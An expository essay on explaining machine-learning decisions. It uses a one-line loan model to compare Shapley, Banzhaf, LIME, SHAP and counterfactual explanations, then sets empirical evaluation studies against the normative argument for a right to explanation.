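# Empirical and normative approaches to explaining machine-learning decisions

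## One refused loan and several explanations of it

Explainable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to account for the outputs of models that have learned their rules from data. Interest in it grew as organisations began using such models to make decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) mentions lending, recruitment, parole and medical treatment. The person a model decides about, called the decision subject, is usually someone other than the loan officer or doctor who uses the model, and either of them may ask why it produced its result. Researchers have built many methods for answering this question, and these can give different answers for the same decision by the same model. Taking an empirical approach means choosing among the methods by how well they score on a test, while taking a normative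 approach means choosing by a moral, legal or political standard that explanations ought to meet.

A model that fits on one line is enough to produce the problem. Suppose a bank's model takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a high income ($I$), a record free of missed payments ($R$) and an address in postcode A ($P$). It approves the loan if the applicant has both a high income and a clean record, or lives in postcode A:

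$$f(I,R,P) = (I \text{ and } R) \text{ or } P$$

Here 1 means "yes" or approval, and 0 means "no" or refusal. One applicant has none of the three features, and the model outputs 0. The bank could give the applicant the rule, which is neither secret nor hard to read. But the applicant may want to know how much each feature mattered, or what would have to change to get the loan, and the rule alone does not settle those questions.

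### Dividing the refusal among the features

A feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a share of the responsibility for an output. The best-known way to compute the shares is a rule from cooperative game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint gain or cost among the people who produced it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging each person's amounts over the two cases gives Alice $7.50 of the $20 total and Bob $12.50.

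Applying this to a model requires a reference case to compare with the refused applicant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley. Here the reference is an applicant who has all three features and whom the model approves. We turn the reference applicant into the refused one by changing one feature at a time, and note which change turns the approval into a refusal. The changes can be made in six possible orders.

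- In four of them, income or payment record changes before postcode does. The address in postcode A holds the approval up until it goes, and by then the other route to a loan has already closed. The change of postcode tips the decision.
- In the two orders that begin with postcode, the approval survives the first change, because a high income and a clean record still suffice. Whichever of those two goes next tips the decision: income in one order, payment record in the other.

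Postcode therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and income and payment record get 1/6 each. (Strictly, the shares are negative, because they account for a fall from 1 to 0.) The shares add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is the defining property of what *The Explanation Game* (2019) calls additive feature attributions.

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the reference applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi, who also consider a refused loan, suggest a reference who matches the applicant on whatever the applicant cannot change, so that the explanation gives shares only to features the applicant could change. If the reference has a high income and a clean record but, like the refused applicant, lives outside postcode A, the same formula gives postcode nothing and the other two features 1/2 each, even though the model and the applicant are unchanged. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*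 (2026) warns that a neutral reference point rarely exists in tabular data, the kind with named columns that lenders use.

### A linear stand-in for the rule

Another way to get a number for each feature is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the original model's outputs and take the numbers from it. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants, so one can list them all, weight them equally, and fit a linear formula to the model's eight outputs by least squares.

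Because the eight applicants cover every combination of features once, each coefficient is the average difference that the feature makes. An address in postcode A turns refusal into approval in three of the four settings of the other two features (the exception is the applicant who already has a high income and a clean record). A high income does so in one setting of four, when the record is clean and the address is outside postcode A. A clean record also does so in one, when the income is high and the address is outside postcode A. The coefficients are therefore 3/4 for postcode and 1/4 each for income and payment record, and the constant term is zero.

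| High income | Clean record | Postcode A | Model's output | Linear surrogate | Sum of Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/4 | 1 |

The surrogate's numbers add up to 5/4, so it overshoots for the applicant who has every feature. These numbers are Banzhaf values, which, like Shapley values, come from cooperative game theory. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that a linear fit over all subsets of features always returns Banzhaf values when the subsets are weighted equally.

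Both sets of numbers come from the same least-squares problem, with different weights on the applicants. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes how different weightings of this problem lead to different known attributions, including Shapley's. With three features, the weighting that returns the Shapley values forces the linear formula to be exact for the refused applicant and the reference applicant, and weights the other six equally. Over all eight applicants, the squared errors of the equally weighted surrogate total 1/2, the minimum for any linear formula. The total for the Shapley shares is 2/3, which is higher because the formula must be exact for those two applicants. The difference between 3/4 and 2/3 therefore comes entirely from the choice of which applicants to fit best.

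### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation does without shares. It states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone whom a lender refuses on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. Their ideal counterfactual alters as little as possible, an idea they take from philosophers' talk of the "closest possible world". As an optimisation problem, the task is to find the nearest alternative input $x'$ that gets the desired result $y'$:

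$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

If the distance $d$ counts changed features, the shortest counterfactual for the refused applicant is "live in postcode A". Postcode is the only feature that would reverse the refusal if changed alone.

That advice may be useless. Verma and colleagues list actionability among the properties a counterfactual should have, meaning that it should change only what the person can change. If this applicant cannot move house, the search must keep postcode fixed, and the shortest remaining counterfactual has to change two features, giving the applicant both a high income and a clean record.

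Someone has to decide which features count as changeable, and published lists differ slightly. Verma and colleagues list age as changeable, though they also say that advice to become ten years younger would be of little use. Sundararajan and Najmi say that applicants cannot reduce their age. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) treats credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio as changeable but the purpose of the loan as fixed, and enforces this by attaching a penalty of $10^8$ to any change in a fixed feature. People do change address, but few can move to get a loan, so this section treats address as fixed.

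There may also be nothing the person can do to get the loan. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) constructs a classifier that refuses everyone with a certain unchangeable feature, whatever else they do. In the loan example, an applicant who could neither raise their income nor change their postcode would be in that position, even though "live in postcode A" would still be a correct counterfactual. Even advice the applicant can follow may go out of date because, as Verma and colleagues point out, a counterfactual guarantees the loan only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant comes back.

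### From eight applicants to real models

Real models take hundreds or thousands of inputs, which often aren't yes-or-no, so nobody can list every possible case. Common methods use the same logic as the loan example but approximate the arithmetic.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned the linear surrogate into a general method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME starts from the case that needs explaining and generates many variants of it, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs each variant through the model and fits a linear formula $g$ to the outputs, minimising

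$$L(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches the model $f$, $\pi_x$ weights each variant by its closeness to the original case $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of features that $g$ may use. The method needs no access to the model's insides. In one of their demonstrations, a text classifier that told Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy turned out to lean on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers.

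LIME weights applicants by their closeness to the refused applicant, whereas the surrogate computed above counted all eight equally. If the fit gives almost no weight to anyone except the refused applicant and the three people who differ from that applicant in only one feature, postcode's coefficient rises towards 1 and the other two fall towards 0, because postcode is the only feature that can change the decision on its own. A medium-sized neighbourhood gives postcode a coefficient between 3/4 and 1. The user chooses the size of the neighbourhood.

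*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularised Shapley's rule as a way to explain predictions, as LIME had popularised the surrogate. Its method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), replaces the single reference applicant with an average. It starts from the model's mean output and measures how that expectation changes as the applicant's features become known one by one, averaging over all possible orders. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the mean output in the loan example is 5/8. SHAP divides the drop from 5/8 to 0 into 11/24 for postcode and 1/12 for each of the other two features, so postcode accounts for about 73% of it. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice the software estimates the values, for example by running the specially weighted regression on a sample of subsets.

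Lundberg and Lee also used a theorem to argue for their numbers. Among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley's satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. The theorem holds for a given way of representing a missing feature, but it does not establish which reference to use. Sundararajan and Najmi think this is enough to make the uniqueness claim meaningless in practice.

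Counterfactual search also scales up, with extra terms in the optimisation. Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers that proposed algorithms for it. The extra terms typically favour changing few features, keep the hypothetical applicant similar to people in the training data, and respect causal links (for example, that people get older while earning a degree).

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all produce post hoc explanations, which people compute after the fact for a model that is too complex to read directly. The alternative is an interpretable model, whose calculation is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short decision tree or the bank's one-line rule. Lundberg and Lee observe that such a model is its own best explanation. A large neural network cannot serve as its own explanation. Its internal state may consist of millions of interdependent variables, and Wachter and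 colleagues consider it extremely challenging to convey that state to laypeople in a form they could reason with.

Lenders should arguably not use opaque models at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should design interpretable models from the start, because attempts to explain opaque ones are likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model. Babic and colleagues share the aim but doubt that it can always be met, because a simple model that performs as well on text, images or electronic health records may be very hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Their objection applies least to a rule that uses three named columns. Large models that process text and images can often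 be explained only by post hoc methods. These explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not describe what the model computed, a problem that did not arise with the one-line rule. For example, a surrogate model that fits well for cases close to one applicant may be badly wrong about another.

### Two ways of choosing

The refused applicant could now receive any of these answers:

- postcode 2/3, income 1/6, payment record 1/6;
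- postcode 3/4, income 1/4, payment record 1/4;
- "live in postcode A";
- "get a high income and a clean record".

All of these explanations are correct, but they answer different questions that the word "why" doesn't distinguish. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about a person who wonders why a filter marked an email as spam. The question is ambiguous until someone specifies what kind of answer would suffice, and explanation algorithms can handle only the versions that can be answered by representing the model as a simple function of attributes that people understand.

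Someone who takes the empirical approach chooses among the explanations by experiment. One could show each explanation to a group of people, ask them to predict the model's decisions about other applicants, and keep the explanation that yields the most correct predictions. The linear surrogate should do well, because anyone who adds up its coefficients and approves every total of at least 1/2 will get all eight decisions right. "Live in postcode A" should do worse, since a reader could easily take postcode for the whole rule and predict a refusal for the well-paid applicant with a clean record who lives elsewhere. Other tests measure fidelity to the model or user satisfaction. Lundberg and Lee reported an early experiment alongside their theorem. They described simple scoring rules to people recruited online, including a sickness score that was higher with one symptom than with two, and asked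 them to divide the credit for a score among the inputs. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with its rivals. The groups were small (30 people for one rule, 52 for the other), and the test assumes, as Lundberg and Lee acknowledge, that a good explanation should match the one given by humans who understand the model.

The normative approach begins with what the bank owes the applicant. Wachter and colleagues propose that explanations should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result. For the refused loan, different explanations serve different aims. "Get a high income and a clean record" gives the applicant something to work towards, but omits the fact that a neighbour across the postcode boundary would have got the loan with neither. "Live in postcode A" offers no practical help,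 but reveals the feature that a lawyer or journalist would ask about, because a postcode can stand in for race or wealth. A person who thinks lenders should not decide by neighbourhood will want the bank to disclose the role of postcode, whatever the prediction scores were. Legal duties to explain decisions, where they exist, also set a normative standard.

### Standards for explanations and reasons for decisions

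"Normative" has another use in this literature, because philosophers of science also set norms for what counts as a good scientific explanation. One classic standard, the deductive-nomological account, requires a general law and particular facts from which the event follows logically. The bank's rule meets this standard. The model refuses everyone who lives outside postcode A and lacks a high income or a clean record, and this applicant fits the description, so it follows that the model refuses the application. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) apply standards from philosophy and the social sciences to methods such as LIME. They conclude that surrogates are less like the explanations people give one another than like scientific models, which are useful approximations within a limited range. Such standards for good explanation do not settle whether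 a bank may treat people differently by postcode, or what it must tell the people it refuses. Here, "normative approach" refers to the ethical, legal and political standards that address those questions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which roughly favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone in fact acts. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood when the donation van visits his university because he knows that the service will test the sample and notify him, and because he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His wish for a free test is his motivating reason, and it completely explains why he gave blood. But it does little to justify what he did, since a doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. If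 he had believed himself healthy and given blood to help strangers, the same act would also have had a good normative reason behind it.

A model has no wishes, so the term "motivating reason" applies to it only by extension, to mean the consideration that produced the decision. In the loan example, that consideration is that the applicant qualified by neither route to approval. A normative reason for the refusal would be something that counts in favour of refusing, for instance that people who have missed payments are less likely to repay, if that is true. The bank might have such a reason even if the model had refused on postcode alone.

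Someone who takes the normative approach need not ask for normative reasons, though the shared word makes the two easy to confuse. An applicant who suspects discrimination by neighbourhood makes a moral demand on the bank, but the demand is for the motivating reason, that is, whether the postcode made the difference.

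## The view that explanations should be chosen by measured performance

A bank could test by experiment which explanation of a loan refusal works best, and defenders of the empirical approach think there is no good alternative to such experiments. Calling a method explainable implies that its output helps the people who read it, for example to understand the model better or catch more of its mistakes. That is a factual claim and may be false. Lundberg and Lee's theorem about Shapley's rule can't show that a loan officer with a list of Shapley shares makes better decisions than one without.

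An untested claim that an explanation is understandable rests on the designer's intuition. Designers are badly placed to judge because they already know how the model works, so its charts look clear to them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender has to check that the receiver got it and understood it. Many of the untested papers they read described a method as obviously intuitive because its output was concise or used natural language, though even a short text in the reader's own language can be confusing. Experts can misjudge too, and Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which domain experts greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to design. They add that no drug company would sell a new drug merely because biological principles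 suggest it should work, and they ask why anyone should release explanations of high-risk decisions on weaker evidence.

Tests can also settle disputes that arguing about formulas can't. In the loan example, an experiment might show whether a postcode share of 2/3 or 3/4 serves a loan officer better, or that the difference doesn't matter to anyone.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made an early and influential case for testing. They observed that researchers usually either showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and looked for the best model in that class. Both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this reasonable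 up to a point, but it left unanswered whether all the models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable, and whether every application needs the same kind of explanation.

On this view, not every system needs explaining. Software that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need it, because mistakes do little harm or because long experience has shown that the software works. Explanations are needed when people can't write everything they care about into the model's objective. For example, a bank may want a fair classifier for loan approval but be unable to put its whole notion of fairness into code. An explanation may then expose a problem that accuracy figures would miss.

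Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, loan officers would decide on applications with and without the explanation, and the researcher would compare their errors. This gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system's actual purpose, but it is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want such experiments to include human-written explanations as a baseline.

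Human-grounded evaluation still tests explanations on people but gives them a simpler task, so lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. They might also say what would have to change to get a different output. Asking people to predict the one-line loan model's decisions about other applicants would be a test of this kind.

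Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, and treats it as a proxy for quality. This is inexpensive, but it assumes that someone has already shown in experiments with people that the property matters.

The choice among these levels should depend on what the researcher claims. A claim that a method helps doctors should be tested with doctors or on a closely related task, whereas a claim that an algorithm finds shorter rule lists can be tested by counting the rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted results at each level to inform the others, and listed the links between levels as open problems. One of those links now looks weak. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite evidence that forward simulation poorly predicts success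 in real tasks, because it doesn't capture what users need to know or how they process an explanation. A bank that chose the explanation with the best simulation scores could therefore end up with one that doesn't help its loan officers.

### How often researchers test on people

Suh and colleagues tried to measure how much of the field follows this advice. With a professional librarian, they searched the Scopus database for papers and preprints whose titles or abstracts combined a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" with "AI" or "machine learning", or used the abbreviation "XAI". They excluded reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. The search returned 18,254 papers, and a narrower search found that 253 of them also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback".

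Three people with a background in explainable AI then scored each of the 253 papers on whether it had tested its method on humans. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported some kind of human evaluation. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives the headline figure of 0.7%.

That figure is probably much too low. The narrower search's terms included "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The calculation counts all of the roughly 18,000 papers that this search left out as untested, although nobody read them. Some of them also had no need for a test, because they used explanations to make scientific discoveries that specialists could check directly. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. An earlier review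 that they cite found a higher rate: of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, one in five had evaluated its method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is a better estimate for prominent work on new methods, though it is still low for a field that is meant to make models understandable.

The number of tests is also a poor measure of their quality. Of the 128 papers with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to stand in for pilots or doctors, and some relied on two or three experts. Some evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Others compared it with an alternative that had obvious logical flaws or grammatical errors.

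### How much an explanation could be worth

Even a careful experiment can be hard to interpret. If an explanation raises users' accuracy by two percentage points, that may be nearly all the improvement available or a small part of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides a way to tell which. It treats an explanation as information and values it by how much it can improve someone's decisions.

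In their framework, a decision task consists of an unknown state of the world $s$, a set of actions $a$, and a utility $u(a,s)$ that scores each action in each state. In their main example, a physician must decide whether to order an invasive biopsy. She scores 1 if she orders it and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders it and the patient is healthy, and a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 if she doesn't order it. An ideal physician therefore orders the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is greater than $\epsilon$. More generally, an ideal agent who sees a signal $v$ updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Their average score is

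$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s) \mid v\big]\Big]$$

Nobody who sees only the same signal can do better on average. Without any signal, the agent knows only how common each state is, and takes whichever single action is best overall. The score for this is $R_\varnothing$. Guo and colleagues then define three quantities that a study might estimate:

- The theoretic value of explanation is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, where $X$ stands for all the features of the case. This is the most that anyone could gain by using the information in the case perfectly.
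- The human-complementary value is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation. It counts only what those decisions don't already reflect.
- The behavioural value is the difference in average score between people who receive the explanation and people who don't, ideally in a randomised experiment.

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation method. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal agent would do with the explanation alone.

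They also prove that an ideal agent who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the software computes the explanation from them and so can't add any information about the case. Explanations can help real people only because people don't have all of this information or don't extract everything from it.

An example with invented numbers shows how to calculate the most that an explanation could add. Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay, and a model that predicts whether each one will is right in 80% of cases. The user sees the prediction and the explanation but not the application itself. The explanation flags 20% of cases as doubtful. The model is right in 30% of the flagged cases and 92.5% of the rest, whichever outcome it predicts.

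| What an ideal user sees | Best policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | Give every applicant the same answer | 50% |
| The prediction | Follow it | 80% |
| The prediction and the flag | Reverse the flagged predictions, follow the others | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 92.5% = 88% |

The explanation is worth at most 8 points to such a user. Suppose an experiment finds that real participants reach 78% without the flag and 81% with it. The behavioural value is 3 points, and the participants are 7 points short of the ideal, so it might be worth training them to use the flag. If the explanation had flagged cases at random, an ideal user would have gained nothing, and a researcher could have known this before recruiting anybody.

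The same flag might be useless to experienced loan officers who read the applications. They might already overrule the model in exactly the doubtful cases, and would then reach 88% without the flag.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to hospital records that included chest X-rays, with $\epsilon$ set at 0.5. An ideal physician with the full record would score about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, higher than one who knew only how common the disease was. They compared four explanations of a model's predictions: LIME, SHAP, the most similar patient with the same predicted label, and the most similar patient with a different one. The similar patients gave an ideal agent more decision-relevant information than LIME or SHAP did, but all four explanations contained much less of it than the record. The explanations also added little to the physicians' decisions, although Guo and colleagues had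 generated those decisions by applying rules to radiology reports.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments with real users have produced discouraging results for some time. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model, varying how many features it used and whether participants could see how it worked. Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. Participants who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A researcher who had measured only how well people could predict the model would have concluded that transparency helped.

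*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and that explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), who re-analysed the data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, describe the paper as a meta-analysis of 74 studies with 370 effect sizes. But beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, because an explanation could help people a great deal and still leave them doing worse than a very accurate model.

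In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) examines more directly what explanations add. His meta-analysis covers 27 articles, three times as many as the only earlier meta-analysis on this question. He included experiments in which participants made yes-or-no classifications and separate groups worked with and without explanations. He excluded experiments in which participants predicted the model's output, so his results concern decisions about the world. He reports effects as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

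| Comparison in Haag's meta-analysis | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, only feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
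| The same, only example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit comes from the model's prediction. People given a prediction and an explanation do clearly better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the prediction alone (7,706 participants). If individual accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation's added effect of 0.09 standard deviations would amount to less than one extra correct decision in a hundred. Even this may be an overestimate, because studies with a high risk of bias report larger gains. When Haag left them out, the effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

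The differences between types of explanation are not significant either, so these data don't give a bank any reason to prefer SHAP to a counterfactual for its loan officers. They also don't show that counterfactuals are useless, because Haag's experiments measured the accuracy of people who use the model, while Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals mainly for the people a decision affects. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a test should match the claim, so testing whether counterfactuals help applicants learn how to get a loan would require a different experiment.

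### What defenders conclude from the weak results

Defenders of the empirical approach can argue that this record reflects badly on the explanation methods rather than on the approach, since nobody would have known about the problem without the experiments. Haag concludes that designers should not assume that adding explanations will improve decisions. Someone who chooses explanations by measured accuracy has to accept that, for some tasks, the best choice may be to show only the prediction.

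Defenders also have reasons to think that the experiments understate what explanations could do. One is that some tasks left little room for improvement. Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. People are bad at this, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available information. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing that participants' own decisions didn't already reflect, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure.

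In the study of deceptive reviews, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95% interval (3 to 10 points) that overlaps heavily with the interval for the LIME highlights (7 to 13). Much of the gain may therefore have had little to do with the information the explanation gave about the model. Finding out requires separate tests of faithfulness and experiments on placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no content. A defender of measurement can accept this and ask for a random explanation as a control in every experiment, much as drug trials use placebos.

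Another reason, according to Berger and colleagues, is that most experiments gave participants no chance to learn. The typical study in their re-analysis had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Participants in such a study can't find out when the model is reliable, however good its explanations are. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with feedback. People given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone ($g$ = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

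This hypothesis is plausible but has little support. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so studies with and without it may have differed in other ways that mattered. Berger and colleagues checked the moderators that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the effect did not change, but they say that only new experiments can establish the cause.

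Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, report a pilot for an experiment of roughly this kind. They asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals using an interpretable model, which they had deliberately weakened by training it on only part of the data. The model had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. Participants saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction and practised on 16 cases, learning the true number after each one. Half had a chatbot to answer questions about the charts, and half had a fixed set of questions and answers. In a later round without feedback or assistance, the participants' predictions were off by about 99 rentals on average, against about 121 for the model. Their success rate at identifying the regions where the model went wrong was 33%, against 17% for guessing.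 The chatbot group did no better than the other.

People can evidently beat a flawed model after seeing its explanations and its mistakes. But all 42 participants saw the charts, so the pilot can't show that the charts helped. Feedback and ordinary knowledge about cycling in the wind might have been enough. Testing this would require four groups: one given both explanations and feedback, one given only explanations, one given only feedback, and one given neither.

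A critic may suspect that defenders will always excuse a poor result by saying that the task was too easy or the training too short. Guo and colleagues' method offers some protection against this. Researchers can first run a small study without explanations, estimate how much people could improve, and calculate how much of that improvement a given explanation could provide. If people have plenty of room to improve and have had time to learn, a failure counts against the explanation. Few of the published experiments meet these conditions, so the evidence gives good reason to doubt that explanations help by default, but much weaker reason to doubt that they can help at all.

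All of this assumes that the purpose of explanations is to produce accurate decisions. Accuracy is easy to score when the outcome eventually becomes known, as it does when a borrower repays. A bank could instead measure how many refused applicants later qualify, or how many find an error in their file. Choosing among these measures is a value judgement, and experiments can only show how well an explanation does on the chosen measure.

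### The same move in research on model internals

A similar argument has appeared in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs internally. Researchers in this field have often tried to reverse-engineer networks, or describe the algorithms they have learned, and have treated understanding as a goal in itself. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to specific problems in making advanced AI safe, as the team itself had done. It proposed measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems, and recommended trying simple methods first. On this view, an elaborate account of a network's internals is justified only if it does better on the task than a simpler method.

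Guo and colleagues support the general direction but think that measuring improvement on a task is not enough. Unless researchers work out the best possible performance, they can't tell whether a poor result comes from the method or from the people using it. In a small audit, they trained two language models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and asked an auditor to identify which kind of model had produced the evidence it was shown. That evidence came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often label. An ideal auditor would have gained little from seeing more than the three most important features. The actual auditor's accuracy kept rising with more features, but the gain was only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, far below what was possible. This auditor was a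 language model that Guo and colleagues used to simulate human decisions, so the result is weak evidence of how much human auditors would gain.

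## The view that explanations are owed to the people affected

The experiments that Haag pooled measured how accurately people decide with a model's help. But the person being judged may also want an explanation, and some philosophers think the decision-maker owes them one even if it makes nobody's decisions more accurate. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to such an explanation, whether or not the law recognises it.

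One of her cases comes from Washington, D.C. In 2009, when only 8% of its eighth graders were performing at grade level in mathematics, the city set out to improve its schools. It introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used the results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had seen colleagues dismissed, asked how the city could justify "evaluating people by a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

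Even if the scores had been accurate, the dismissed teachers would have had no way to confirm this, correct a mistake in their records, or learn beforehand what would keep them in their jobs.

### The interest behind the right

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right limits what powerful people and institutions may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so a proposed right has to meet three conditions. It must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. And the burden it imposes must be one that nobody could reasonably reject.

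The interest she has in mind is what she calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of three abilities:

- representation, or telling decision-makers about one's interests and values, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule;
- agency, or planning one's behaviour around the rules, as people do when they spend years qualifying for a job;
- accountability, or getting mistakes and unfair decisions put right.

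These abilities depend on one another. Spending years on a qualification makes little sense unless one can expect the selectors to apply their rules properly or correct their errors.

Vredenburgh thinks the interest becomes weighty enough for a right when an institution is hierarchical and people can't avoid it. A friend who turns down a dinner invitation, by contrast, doesn't have to explain the rule behind the decision. In a hierarchy, some people can set rules for others and punish those who break them, so the others need protection against arbitrary decisions. Senior officials also know little about the lives of the people they make rules for, and those people know little about how the institution works.

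She counts an institution as non-voluntary if it exercises coercive or manipulative power that people can't escape, or if it distributes goods that matter for justice. This includes many private firms as well as the state, because few people can do without a job or credit. In such institutions, she argues, fairness and legitimacy require informed self-advocacy. A state may not legitimately punish people who had no opportunity to learn the law and obey it. A competition for jobs is unfair if only some of the candidates can find out what the employer is looking for.

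The argument applies to human decisions as well as algorithmic ones. In her other main example, Kafka's *The Trial*, human officials arrest, try and execute Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. Opaque software adds to this old problem, for example when a platform automatically removes workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

### Which explanations the right covers

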